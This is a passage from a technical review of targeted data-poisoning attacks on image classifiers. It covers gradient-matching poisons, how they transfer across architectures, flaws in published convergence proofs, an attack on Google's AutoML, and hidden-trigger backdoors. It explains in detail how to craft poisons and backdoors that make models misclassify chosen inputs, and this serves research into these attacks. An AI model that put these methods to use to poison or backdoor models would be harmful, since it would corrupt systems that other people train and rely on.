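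| Surrogate | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Transfer between these models is lopsided. Poisons from the convolutional network did more damage to logistic regression than the direct attack did, but poisons from logistic regression did only about a quarter of the direct attack's damage to the convolutional network. A cosine is the same in both directions, so if the linear approximation held, the share of the direct attack's damage that transfers should also be about the same both ways, at least for poisons that start from the same images. Alignment alone therefore can't explain these results, although Lu and colleagues measured accuracy and not gradients.

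Lu and colleagues also found that older attacks on simple classifiers weaken as the training set grows, even when the share of poisons stays at 3%. Results from 500 training images may therefore overstate how well the same attacks would work on a victim trained on tens of thousands. Attacks can also be less effective when the surrogate and victim differ in structure. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), which studies attacks on recommender systems, reports that poisons optimised on one fixed surrogate overfit to it.

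### A different cosine from the one gradient matching optimises

Input-gradient alignment is related to poison–target alignment, but one can be high while the other is low. If we replace the inverse matrix in the poisoning formula with the identity, the formula becomes, up to sign, the derivative with respect to the pixels of the inner product between the parameter gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss. Gradient matching optimises the normalised version of this inner product. The cosine of Demontis and colleagues therefore compares the slopes of two objectives, while the matching loss is the value of one of them, and two functions can have the same slope but different values.

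The small models from the worked example show how much the two cosines can differ. For the weak pair, with target $(1, 0.2)$ and poison $(-0.1, 1)$, the similarity $K$ rises fastest when the poison moves in the direction $(1, 0.2)$ on the linear model and $(11, 0.45)$ on the two-layer model with $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 0.5)$. The cosine between these directions is 0.99, so attackers on the two models would alter the poison in almost the same way. Yet the poison–target alignment is 0.10 on the linear model and −0.13 on the two-layer model, so the same poison helps the attacker on the first and works against them on the second.

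High input-gradient alignment still helps the attacker, because a change that improves the poison on the surrogate will also improve it on the victim, at least at first. But it does not show how well the poison will work on the victim when crafting ends, so it is only an analogy for the transfer of gradient-matching poisons between deep networks.

The poisons of Demontis and colleagues lower accuracy on a whole set of held-out images, whereas gradient matching tries to make the victim give one image a chosen label. Two models' gradients may align much more closely when averaged over many images than for a single unusual target.

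Finally, the poisoning formula describes a victim that has finished training and reached a minimum, whereas gradient-matching poisons have to work throughout training.

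## ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: alignment over a whole training run

Geiping and colleagues tracked alignment on a ResNet-18 through all 40 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. The average training batch pushed the poisoned network towards the attacker's label throughout. It pushed a clean network towards that label at first and then away from it. This is direct evidence about a victim, but it concerns whole batches and comes from one poisoned and one clean network. They also offer a proof that alignment leads the victim to the attacker's goal, but only part of the proof holds.

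### When a training step helps the attacker

Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's training loss, $g_{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial gradient at the same weights, and $\gamma$ the angle between them. The argument assumes that the adversarial loss is smooth, meaning that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes its gradient by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. If $L$ is large, the gradient can change quickly, so using it to predict the loss is reliable only over short distances.

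The victim moves its weights by $-\alpha g$. Going by the current slope, the adversarial loss should fall by $\alpha$ times the inner product of the two gradients. The slope may change along the way, and smoothness limits how much damage that can do:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\;-\;\alpha\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma\;+\;\tfrac{L}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\|g\|^2$$

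The gain grows in proportion to the step size and the possible damage grows with its square, so a short enough step always helps if the cosine is positive. Geiping and colleagues use a slightly looser inequality without the factor of one half. From it they get a condition under which the adversarial loss is sure to fall:

$$\alpha L \;<\; \cos\gamma\;\frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g\|}$$

A larger training gradient makes the step longer and so more likely to overshoot, which is why $\|g\|$ belongs in the denominator. The proposition in the main text inverts the ratio, putting the training gradient in the numerator, but the proof in the appendix has it correct.

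The printed version is false. One counterexample is a model with a single parameter $\theta = 1$ and adversarial loss $\theta^2/2$, for which $L = 1$ and the adversarial gradient is 1. If the training gradient is 10, in the same direction, a step size of 0.5 takes $\theta$ from 1 to −4 and raises the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 8. The printed condition allows this step because it only requires a step size below about 10, while the appendix condition requires one below 0.1.

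When the adversarial gradient is the longer of the two, the printed condition is just stricter than necessary. This is probably usual while the victim still classifies the target correctly, since one confidently "wrong" example tends to have a longer gradient than an average over many examples the network gets right. The error matters more once the attack has nearly succeeded and the adversarial gradient has shrunk.

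### What the proof can promise

Under the proposition, if the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero and the victim converges to a stationary point of the adversarial loss. Bisberg and Rose, in their online analysis of *Witches' Brew*, call this point a local optimum, which is a stronger claim. A stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero, including a plateau where the loss on the target is still high and the network still classifies the target correctly.

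Even the weaker claim does not follow. A counterexample keeps the adversarial loss $\theta^2/2$, uses the training loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, and starts at $\theta = 2$ with a step size of 0.1. Both gradients stay positive, so the cosine is 1 at every step, and every step easily meets the appendix condition. The victim converges to $\theta = 1$, where its training loss is lowest. The adversarial loss falls from 2 to 0.5 and stays there, although its gradient is still 1. The proof fails because it treats each step as if it were as long as the condition allows, while real steps shrink along with the training gradient. Zoutendijk's classical theorem, on which the proposition is based, requires a step-size rule that excludes very short steps.

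Only the one-step result still holds: a short step along a well-aligned gradient lowers the adversarial loss. The total decrease depends on how far training moves the victim's parameters before the model has fitted its training data.

Several assumptions also fit real training poorly. The proposition describes gradient descent on the whole training set, but the victim used batches of 128 and momentum of 0.9, so a gradient from ten steps ago still has about 35% of its original weight in the current update. ResNet-18 uses ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, so strictly speaking no finite $L$ exists. The proposition also requires a condition on the cosine with the full training gradient, while the matching loss involves only the poisons, though Geiping and colleagues use the same symbol for both. Lowering the matching loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the proposition's condition holds.

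Geiping and colleagues tried to check the condition numerically on a poisoned and a clean network. They did not know $L$, so they set $\alpha L$ to 1, arguing that gradient descent on the training loss would not converge if it were larger. But that argument is about the smoothness of the training loss, while the condition depends on the smoothness of the adversarial loss. The average loss over 50,000 images can be much smoother than the loss on a single mislabelled one. Even with $\alpha L$ at 1, the condition is hard to meet, because at a cosine of 0.02 the adversarial gradient would have to be more than 50 times as long as the training gradient.

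A newer result avoids assuming alignment at every step. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poison the fine-tuning of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They assume a limit on how fast alignment can change as the weights move, and derive a bound from the alignment at the start:

$$\mathcal{T}(\theta_H)\;\le\;\mathcal{T}(\theta_0)-H\eta\left(A_0-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big[L_A G\,(H-1)+L_{\mathcal{T}}G^2\big]\right)$$

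Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, $H$ the number of steps, $\eta$ the step size and $A_0$ the inner product of the attacker's gradient and the training gradient at the first step. $G$ is the maximum norm of the training gradient, $L_A$ bounds how fast the inner product can change, and $L_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the smoothness constant of $\mathcal{T}$. The term in square brackets is a penalty for drift that grows with every step, so the guarantee improves for a while and then weakens.

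This requires the attacker to know the alignment at the victim's starting weights. Jian and Yang can assume that knowledge because their victim fine-tunes a public model that the attacker can also download. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch starts from random weights that the attacker never sees, so alignment for this victim has to be measured during training.

### The measured curves

Geiping and colleagues averaged the batch alignment over each epoch of training. In the first phase, the average was positive on both the poisoned and the clean network. After that, it stayed positive on the poisoned network but was negative on the clean one. Training on clean data therefore raised the adversarial loss in this later period, and changing 1% of the images was enough to reverse the sign of the alignment.

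They do not explain why the clean network starts out positive. The multi-class formula from the worked example suggests a reason. An untrained network gives nearly every image the same prediction, whatever the image contains. If it also treats all images as equally similar and the classes are balanced, the inner product of the adversarial gradient and the average training gradient is proportional to

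$$p_1^2+\dots+p_{10}^2-p_{\text{adv}}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$. Suppose it gives one class a probability of 0.5 and each of the others about 0.056. The result is then about 0.22 for any of the nine neglected labels. Training begins by removing a bias that hurts almost every label, and this helps the wrong label along with the right ones. Once the network can tell the classes apart, that shared benefit runs out, and the pull of correctly labelled otters is left.

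The learning rate, or step size $\alpha$, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 14, 24 and 35. Each drop makes the condition for descent ten times easier to meet, so even a slight positive alignment is likely to lower the adversarial loss, but it also makes each step's contribution ten times smaller. Steps before the first drop account for about 93% of the sum of step sizes over the whole run. The weights do not necessarily cover 93% of their distance in that time, because the gradients also change in length, but late alignment has far less effect than early alignment.

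Networks also tend to fit their training data much more closely right after a learning-rate drop, which shrinks the gradients of the clean examples. Geiping and colleagues plotted the epochs from the first drop onwards separately, on a finer scale. However, they measured only one schedule, so the effect of the drops cannot be separated from that of longer training.

The sign of alignment should show up in the adversarial loss. Huang and colleagues have the more informative loss curves, although they made their poisons by looking two training steps ahead rather than by gradient matching. They trained 72 copies of ResNet-20 at each of three poisoning levels, with the same target bird and the adversarial label "dog". Their loss is below zero exactly when the network classifies the bird as a dog. It started at about the same level in all the networks. Without poisons, it rose to around 12. With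 a 0.5% budget, it dropped slightly and then hovered around zero, so only some of the networks were fooled. With a 5% budget, it fell to around −6. The rise without poisons is what we would expect if alignment were negative. At the 0.5% budget, the poisons seem to have roughly cancelled the push from the clean data. Accuracy on the training and validation images was indistinguishable between the three levels.

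### What an average over batches hides

The proposition requires alignment at nearly every step. An epoch average cannot establish this, because it can be positive even if a large minority of steps raise the adversarial loss. At a 1% budget, about 28% of batches of 128 contain no poison and another 36% contain exactly one. On a batch without poisons, the poisoned victim takes the same kind of step as a clean network would.

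Averaging cosines also ignores gradient length. Suppose one batch has a cosine of 0.10 and a gradient of length 0.2, and another has a cosine of −0.02 and a gradient of length 5. The average cosine is 0.04, but the first batch pushes 0.02 units in the attacker's direction and the second pushes 0.10 units the other way, so together they hurt the attack.

Geiping and colleagues say that the sign of these curves matters more than the size. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) cites a later paper by Geiping for the statement that alignment "remains large" during training, but the ResNet-18 curves do not support a claim about size. The curves also come from a single poisoned network, and Geiping and colleagues give no matching curve for a victim on which the attack failed. Without one, we cannot tell whether positive alignment distinguishes successful attacks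 from failed ones.

### Poisons against clean examples

The small batch values are less surprising once we split the training gradient into two parts. If $\rho$ is the budget, $g_c$ the average gradient of the clean examples and $g_p$ the average gradient of the poisons, then

$$g=(1-\rho)\,g_c+\rho\,g_p$$

The push towards the adversarial label is the component of $g$ along the adversarial gradient. Each part contributes its weight times its length times its cosine. Take an invented example with a 1% budget, a poison gradient of length 5 with a cosine of 0.3, and a clean gradient with a cosine of −0.02:

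| Length of clean gradient | Push from clean examples | Push from poisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0198 | +0.0150 | −0.0048 |
| 0.5 | −0.0099 | +0.0150 | +0.0051 |

The clean gradient outweighs the poisons when its length is 1, but the poisons outweigh it when its length is 0.5, with the crossover at about 0.76. The poisons are the same in both rows, so the attack can start to succeed just because the victim has learned the clean data better. This is one way the drops in learning rate could help the attacker.

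The example also shows that whole-batch alignment can be a weak signal. If the clean and poison gradients are perpendicular, the total in the second row corresponds to a cosine of 0.01, even though the poison–target alignment is 0.3. Poisons can therefore match the target well when the batch alignment is near zero, and a positive batch alignment reveals little about how well they match it. Measuring the poisons' own cosine on the victim requires a separate experiment, which other researchers have run for hidden-trigger poisons.

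Jian and Yang turn the same split into a formula for the smallest workable budget. Let $\psi_c$ and $\psi_p$ be the average inner products of the attacker's gradient with the clean and the poison gradients. To push the total above a threshold $\kappa$, the number of poisons per clean example must exceed

$$\frac{\kappa-\psi_c}{\psi_p-\kappa}$$

and $\psi_p$ must itself be above $\kappa$. With a threshold of zero, the invented example needs about 1.3 poisons per hundred clean images when the clean gradient has length 1, and 0.67 when it has length 0.5.

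The poisons also do not contribute equally. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons, and the smallest subset they found that still made the attack succeed on a network trained from scratch contained 40 images, or 8%. More than 90% of batches would contain none of these 40. During training, the gradients of the 40 poisons grew more similar to the target's and, after a few epochs, very different from one another. Poisons whose gradients differ this way can still have a high combined alignment. By the formula in the worked example, 40 poisons that each have a cosine of 0.10 with the adversarial gradient and 0.01 with one another have a combined alignment of 0.54.

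The clean examples' push depends on the target, and Xu and colleagues estimated each target's vulnerability without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often, over all networks and all 40 epochs, each test image was labelled correctly. Among aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time against the 50 images labelled correctly most often and 93.83% of the time against the 50 labelled correctly least often.

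The state of the finished network predicted success poorly by comparison. In one test, Xu and colleagues tried to make networks classify aeroplanes as birds, and compared images that the final networks classified with near certainty. The success rate was 47% for the group with an average score of 0.996 over training and 91% for the group with an average of 0.925, although the final networks were if anything slightly more confident about the second group. An image's history during training evidently contains information that the final weights do not show, and the attacker's matching loss, computed at one set of final weights, might miss it too.

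The comparisons above use targets with extreme scores. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between the score and attack success was only −0.14. The score also doesn't measure gradients, so the clean examples' push is only one possible explanation for the correlation. A test with smaller budgets fits that explanation, though. With fewer poisons, differences in how strongly the clean examples push the target toward its correct class should matter more. For dogs, the success rates for high-scoring and low-scoring targets were 96% and 99% at a 1% budget, but 26% and 66% at 0.1%.

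If the full gradient is zero at the end of training, the weighted poison gradient must be equal and opposite to the weighted clean gradient. Three members of Xu's group had earlier used this requirement to derive a lower bound on the poison budget, below which no set of poisons can hold a model at the chosen weights. Xu and colleagues applied the bound to weights they found by taking a clean ResNet-18 and moving it along the target's adversarial gradient until the label flipped. For the easiest and hardest adversarial labels in each class, the average bound was between 0.04% and 0.34%. The usual 1% budget is well above that, but exceeding the bound does not ensure that training will reach those weights, or that small changes to real images can produce the required poison gradients.

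### How long the surrogate has to train

To find out how finished the attacker's single surrogate must be, Geiping and colleagues crafted poisons on surrogates they had trained for different numbers of epochs, always with a 1% budget. With a perturbation bound of 16, a surrogate trained for only 20 epochs could be enough. With a bound of 8, success kept improving as the surrogate trained for longer. (The appendix gives the bound as 8 in both cases, but it describes the first as the easier one for the attacker, so 16 must be meant.)

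An attacker who can alter the images more can therefore use a cruder surrogate. One possible reason is that larger changes can bring a poison closer to a copy of the target, whose gradient would match the target's on any network. Tighter bounds force the poison to rely on particular features of the surrogate, which are more likely to match the victim's if both networks are well trained. But Geiping and colleagues measured only attack success here, so the link to alignment is an inference.

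Huang and colleagues, by contrast, needed about 24 surrogates and had to restart them regularly from new random weights. When they used the original starting weights throughout, success fell from 60% to 51%. Their two-step look-ahead may explain part of the difference, because it depends on the size of the gradients at that stage of training as well as their direction. When Geiping and colleagues replaced the cosine with the squared distance between the gradients, which also counts size, success on ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. The squared distance did better than the cosine only on thin networks with a base width below 16, compared with the usual 64.

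Another ablation tested poisons crafted on a single surrogate. When neither the attacker nor the victim randomly cropped and flipped the images, the poisons succeeded on all 80 newly initialised victims, eight for each of ten targets. Success fell to 32.5% when only the victim used these augmentations, and recovered to 91.25% when the attacker also used them while crafting. In this setting, the poisons still worked with new starting weights and a new batch order, but lost most of their effect when the victim saw slightly different versions of the images from the ones the attacker had optimised.

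## From ResNet-18 to other architectures and a commercial service

Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 can still work when the victim has new starting weights and a new batch order, but an attacker often does not know the victim's architecture. Gradient-matching poisons succeed on other architectures at rates from under 10% to 80%, depending on the networks, the perturbation bound and the matching loss. Researchers usually credit this transfer to gradient alignment that carries over from the surrogate to the victim. However, no study up to late 2026 seems to have measured poison–target alignment on a victim whose architecture differs from the surrogate's.

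### The 2020 benchmark

Geiping and colleagues ran their attack on a public benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues released in 2020 to compare poisoning methods. It consists of 100 fixed cases on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a perturbation bound of 8. The attacker crafts the poisons on a ResNet-18. The victim, trained from scratch, is a ResNet-18, a MobileNet-V2 or a VGG11, an older design without a ResNet's shortcut connections. None of the four earlier attacks tested succeeded more than 4% of the time against any of the three.

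| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two ResNet-18s, two MobileNet-V2s, two VGG11s | 49% | 38% | 35% |

With 100 cases per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard error of roughly five to seven percentage points. The drop from ResNet-18 to MobileNet-V2 in the first row could therefore be due to chance, but the drop to VGG11 is far too large to be.

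Adding three more ResNet-18 surrogates did not improve the attack on VGG11, but an ensemble that included two VGG11s raised success from 8% to 35%. VGG11 is therefore vulnerable to these poisons, and the 8% must largely be due to a poor match between the ResNet-18 surrogate and the VGG11 victim. The mixed ensemble also did about as well on ResNet-18 as the single surrogate, so one set of images can work against three architectures at once. Including two MobileNets in the ensemble barely changed success on MobileNet-V2, so poisons from ResNet-18 were apparently already about as effective against that victim as the attack could make them within this bound.

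### ImageNet and Google's AutoML

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues crafted poisons on several common networks and trained other networks on the poisoned data, with a poison budget of 0.1% and a perturbation bound of 16. The attacker used no information about the victim network. Poisons crafted on one architecture could make another misclassify the target. The success rate for each pair of networks is an average over ten runs, so a single success changes it by ten percentage points. The results are good evidence that poisons transfer between architectures on a dataset with a thousand classes, but weak evidence of how often they do.

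Geiping and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained an image classifier on whatever data a customer uploaded, without knowing the classifier's design. Huang and colleagues had already poisoned the service with CIFAR-10 images. Geiping and colleagues uploaded nearly 950,000 ImageNet photographs, including poisons meant to get the otter labelled as a Labrador. They had crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18 with a 0.1% budget and a bound of 32, larger than in their other ImageNet experiments. The service trained five models, each with about 69% accuracy on the validation images. Labrador was among the five most likely labels for the otter in all five models and came first in one.

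By the usual criterion, the attack succeeded in one of five runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate for this case could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. All five runs used the same target and poisons, so they can't be used to estimate the success rate for other targets. The top-five result is harder to interpret because Geiping and colleagues don't report where an AutoML model trained on clean data ranks Labrador.

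The low rate could also come from differences in training rather than architecture, since the attackers did not know how Google trained its models. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, used ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim and varied only the random crops and flips. Poisons crafted with these augmentations succeeded 82% of the time when the victim was also trained with them, but only 12% when it was not.

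### Newer transfer results

Chen and colleagues have also published a fuller grid of surrogates and victims. Their target is a particular car seen from any angle, rather than one photograph. The attacker has ten pictures of the car, and the test uses the remaining ninety or so per car. The budget is 1% of CIFAR-10 and the bound is 16. The attacker minimises the usual cosine matching loss multiplied by the squared distance between the two gradients, so the gradients' lengths also matter. The rows below are surrogates and the columns are victims. LeViT is an image network that combines convolution with attention.

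| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 | LeViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 41% | 17% | 10% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 61% | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| VGG11 | 80% | 74% | 84% | 61% |
| LeViT | 33% | 14% | 57% | 82% |

When the surrogate and the victim share an architecture, all four success rates are between 82% and 90%, so an attacker who knows the architecture can poison any of these networks about equally well. When the architectures differ, the rates range from 10% to 80%. The attack on VGG11 succeeded 84% of the time with poisons from another VGG11 and 17% of the time with poisons from ResNet-18. These results support the inference from the 2020 benchmark more directly than the mixed ensemble did, because each set of poisons comes from a single architecture.

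Transfer between ResNet-18 and VGG11 is also very uneven, at 17% in one direction and 80% in the other. Input-gradient alignment is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference by itself. Poison–target alignment could, because each direction uses a different set of poisons, with its own cosine similarity on the network it transfers to.

ResNet-18, the surrogate that most papers use, transferred worst on average in this grid. Chen and colleagues found this surprising and noted that VGG11, the best surrogate, has no shortcut connections. But Huang and colleagues had seen nearly the opposite with their two-step method. Their ResNet-20 poisons transferred to the other two architectures more than 70% of the time, while VGG13 poisons transferred less well to ResNet-20 than ResNet-20 poisons did to VGG13. They suggested that this might be because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation,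 which rescales activations within each batch. Neither paper tests its suggested explanation in isolation, and their combined results don't suggest that any one architecture is the best surrogate in general.

*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023), which is unrelated to the similarly named work on recommender systems, reports higher rates for poisons from ResNet-18. It uses the ordinary gradient-matching attack on single images, with a 1% budget, a bound of 16 and 160 epochs of victim training. The attack succeeded 73% of the time on ResNet-18, 69% on MobileNet-V2, 43% on VGG11 and 36% on a pretrained vision transformer. The paper's own method shifts the surrogate's weights slightly before updating the poisons, so that they depend less on one set of weights. This raised the four rates to 80%, 75%, 48% and 42%. The gains were similar on ResNet-18 and the other victims, so the method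 strengthens the attack overall but does not specifically improve transfer between architectures.

The published rates for ResNet-18 poisons on VGG11 are therefore 8%, 17% and 43%. The lowest comes from the tightest bound, as we would expect, but the other two differ by more than a factor of two even though they share a bound of 16. Those two experiments used different targets and losses and trained their victims for different lengths of time, so rates from different experiments are of little use for comparing architectures.

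### Vision transformers

Whether two networks belong to the same family is evidently a poor guide to how well poisons transfer between them. In Chen and colleagues' grid, the transformer LeViT was the hardest victim for poisons from two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, but poisons from a third, VGG11, succeeded on it 61% of the time. Poisons from VGG11 also succeeded 41% of the time on Swin V2, a newer transformer. In the other direction, poisons from LeViT succeeded on VGG11 57% of the time, compared with 17% for poisons from ResNet-18.

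Peery (2023), in *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked DeiT, a small vision transformer, using another DeiT as the surrogate. Victims resisted the attack when fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with the recommended heavy augmentation, which includes blending pairs of training images. With light augmentation on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on all eight victims. Peery concluded that transformers have some natural robustness. But the heavy-augmentation result comes from one attempt at a 0.1% budget, while the eight successes used a 1% budget, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the network from the effects of augmentation, budget and dataset.

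A third experiment by Peery is more relevant to alignment. The victim resumed training from the surrogate's weights, with the heavy augmentation and the 0.1% budget, and this time the poisons worked. When the victim started from the public pretrained weights instead, the poisons failed. We would expect this if the gradients match at the surrogate's weights and the match weakens elsewhere. However, this was a single trial, and Peery did not measure the cosine on either victim.

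### Is alignment the reason?

If alignment explains transfer between architectures, the poison–target cosine on the victim should be high where the attack succeeds and low where it fails. In the 2020 benchmark, it should be low on VGG11 for poisons from ResNet-18 and higher for poisons from the mixed ensemble. Geiping and colleagues did not compute it for that benchmark. Their alignment curves from training cover only ResNet-18 and whole batches, and for other architectures they cite earlier work on other kinds of alignment. Fowl, a co-author of *Witches' Brew*, repeats the remark about other architectures with the same citations in *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), but adds no new measurement. Chen and colleagues plotted the cosine only during poison crafting.

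The success rates have other possible explanations, and the existing results speak against some of them more than others.

Differences in how easily victims can be poisoned are unlikely to be the main reason transfer success varies, because the order of the victims changes with the attacker's poisons. Poisons from ResNet-18 succeeded more often on MobileNet-V2 (41%) than on VGG11 (17%), while poisons from LeViT succeeded more often on VGG11 (57%) than on MobileNet-V2 (14%). Changing the loss can also reverse the order. Chen and colleagues reran the 2020 benchmark with poisons from one ResNet-18, but minimised the squared distance between the gradients instead of the cosine loss. Success fell from 36% to 7% on MobileNet-V2 and rose from 8% to 30% on VGG11.

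Differences between victims could still explain part of the variation. One way to check is to use Xu and colleagues' poisoning distance, the size of the smallest step along the adversarial gradient that flips the target's label on a clean model. Computing it for the same targets on a clean ResNet-18 and a clean VGG11 would estimate, without any poisons, how easily each model's prediction can be changed. Xu and colleagues themselves assume an attacker who knows the architecture, because surrogate-based attacks suffer a "severe performance drop".

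**The poisons may contain features that many networks learn.** Small changes to an image can carry information about another class that people cannot see. Fowl altered training images so that a network misclassified them. New networks trained on these images with their original labels did badly on clean images, but did much better when Fowl replaced the labels with the first network's wrong predictions. Random noise did not do the same harm, so the altered images seem to contain features of the wrong class. Similarly, a Labrador poison might contain features that many networks associate with the otter, and training would teach them to associate those features with the Labrador.

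If so, a clean network of another architecture should already treat the poisons as more similar to the target than ordinary Labrador images are, and the poisons should have some effect on other images with the same features. When the attacker had only one photograph of a car, Chen and colleagues found that the poisons worked on views close to that photograph but rarely on the same car from other angles. Geiping and colleagues found that, in a victim's feature space, poisons were distributed much like clean images and did not collide with the target. So any shared features are probably specific to one view, and they do not show up as a simple overlap in the network's final features.

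Shared features could cause gradient alignment, so the two are not necessarily competing explanations. If different architectures learn similar features, a poison and its target may be similar on all of them, which would align their gradients. We could distinguish the two explanations only if poisons often succeeded on victims where the cosine was low.

**A poison's gradient can have the right direction but be too short.** Clean examples can then outweigh it, so Chen and colleagues include gradient length in the loss. On the 2020 benchmark, their combined loss with one ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 52% of the time on ResNet-18, 42% on MobileNet-V2 and 20% on VGG11. The VGG11 rate is two and a half times that of the cosine loss.

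This weakens the simple reading of the 8%. VGG11 was not immune, and the loss, as well as the choice of surrogate, may have been part of the problem. If so, the poison–target alignment on VGG11 could have been reasonably high even when the attack failed. However, success on ResNet-18 itself fell from 45% to 19% with the squared-distance loss, which is a reason not to rely on length alone.

The training procedure changes along with the architecture. Geiping and colleagues started ResNets at a learning rate of 0.1, and VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 at 0.01. Chen and colleagues likewise used 0.1 for ResNet-18 and 0.01 for the other networks, and trained LeViT for 100 epochs instead of 40. These are sensible choices for accuracy, but a smaller step size or a longer run can change how the poisons act on the victim. If this effect matters, the same poisons should succeed at noticeably different rates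 when one architecture is trained on different schedules.

### Measuring alignment on the victim

Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the 2020 benchmark and saving each victim's weights after every epoch. For each saved set of weights, they would compute the adversarial gradient and the gradient of the 500 poisons, then record the cosine between the two and the length of each. This would take little computation compared with training the victim.

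If poisons from ResNet-18 had a low cosine on VGG11 and poisons from the mixed ensemble had a clearly higher one, that would be good evidence that alignment explains the difference. If the cosines were similar but the poison gradients were longer in the successful attacks, length would be the better explanation. Victim architectures could also differ in how much alignment an attack needs, so that the same cosine would go with different success rates. Comparing successful and failed attacks on the same architecture would help separate this from the effect of the poisons.

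An outside researcher could not run this test on AutoML, because it requires the victim's weights throughout training.

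## Hidden-trigger poisons: alignment after the surrogate is retrained

In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) computed the poison–target alignment on victims during training, which nobody had done in the experiments on other architectures. Poisons with higher alignment succeeded more often, but the comparison covers only three conditions, and the surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18s. They also retrained the surrogate on the poisons during crafting to keep it close to a victim trained on them. This made the attack much stronger on victims of the same architecture, but the success rate of poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 still fell by more than half on other networks.

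### From one image to a patched class

The attacks so far mostly target one photograph that the attacker knows in advance. A backdoor attack instead trains the victim model to respond to a trigger, here a small colourful square. The attacker picks a source class, such as dogs, and an adversarial label, such as cat. The attacker wants the victim to classify ordinary dogs correctly but label any dog as a cat when the square is pasted onto the picture. The square covers about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image (8 by 8 pixels) and less than 2% of an ImageNet image.

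The trigger is "hidden" because the square never appears in the training data. The poisons are correctly labelled cats with each pixel changed by at most 16 intensity levels. An earlier attack by Saha and colleagues had the same aim. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that it adapted the method of Shafahi and colleagues, altering the poisons until their internal representations were close to those of patched images. Like that method, it works poorly when the victim is trained from scratch. When Souri and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 victims trained this way, it succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 78.84% for their own attack.

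To use gradient matching for this goal, they replaced the loss on one target with an average over $K$ training images from the source class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_k+p,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

$x_k+p$ is a source image with the patch $p$ pasted on. The adversarial gradient is the gradient of this average, and the poison–target alignment is its cosine with the poison gradient, as before. The attack success rate is now the share of patched test images that receive the adversarial label, averaged over runs with randomly chosen class pairs.

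Matching several targets at once is harder than matching one. Geiping and colleagues saw success fall from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36.25% with four. But patched dog images all contain the same square, so their adversarial gradients may share a component that the poisons can match.

### Why a clean surrogate misjudges the victim

In the basic version of the attack, the surrogate is a single network trained on clean data, and its weights stay frozen for all 250 crafting steps. But the victim trains on the poisons, which move its weights away from those of a clean network. Souri and colleagues suspected that the poisons overfit to the clean surrogate.

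As in the worked example, a poison produces only a small gradient in a model that already classifies it correctly. A clean surrogate has not trained on the altered images, so it can overestimate the gradients of those that the victim learns early. The victim's similarities between images may also change as it learns from the poisons.

Souri and colleagues therefore retrained the surrogate while crafting the poisons. With four retrainings, the attacker alternates between optimising the poisons for 50 steps and training the surrogate for 40 epochs on the full training set, including the current poisons, and ends with 50 steps after the fourth retraining. Including the first clean training, this takes 200 epochs of surrogate training, far fewer than the method of Huang and colleagues needs.

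Retraining moves the surrogate towards the victim's final weights, but the matching loss still does not account for the weights the victim passes through during training. The retrained surrogate has also always learned the previous version of the poisons, because the attacker changes them after each retraining.

In a second technique, the attacker poisons the cat images with the largest training gradients on the clean surrogate, rather than random ones, because these images have the most influence on the victim's weights.

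### Alignment on the victim, epoch by epoch

In an appendix, Souri and colleagues plot the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the poison gradient for each epoch of a ResNet-18 victim's training on CIFAR-10. Their curves isolate the poisons, whereas Geiping and colleagues had plotted whole batches, in which clean images dilute the poisons.

The first victim was trained on clean data, and the attack almost never succeeds on it. Its curve uses unaltered images of the adversarial class in place of poisons. The second was trained on basic poisons, made without selection or retraining, which succeed 33.95% of the time. The third was trained on poisons made with both techniques, which succeed 85.27% of the time. Alignment was far higher for this strongest attack.

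This is good evidence that poison–target alignment can carry over to a network with new starting weights, and that it accompanies attack success. But Souri and colleagues do not report the surrogate's cosine for the same poisons, so the curves don't show how much of the original alignment remained on the victim.

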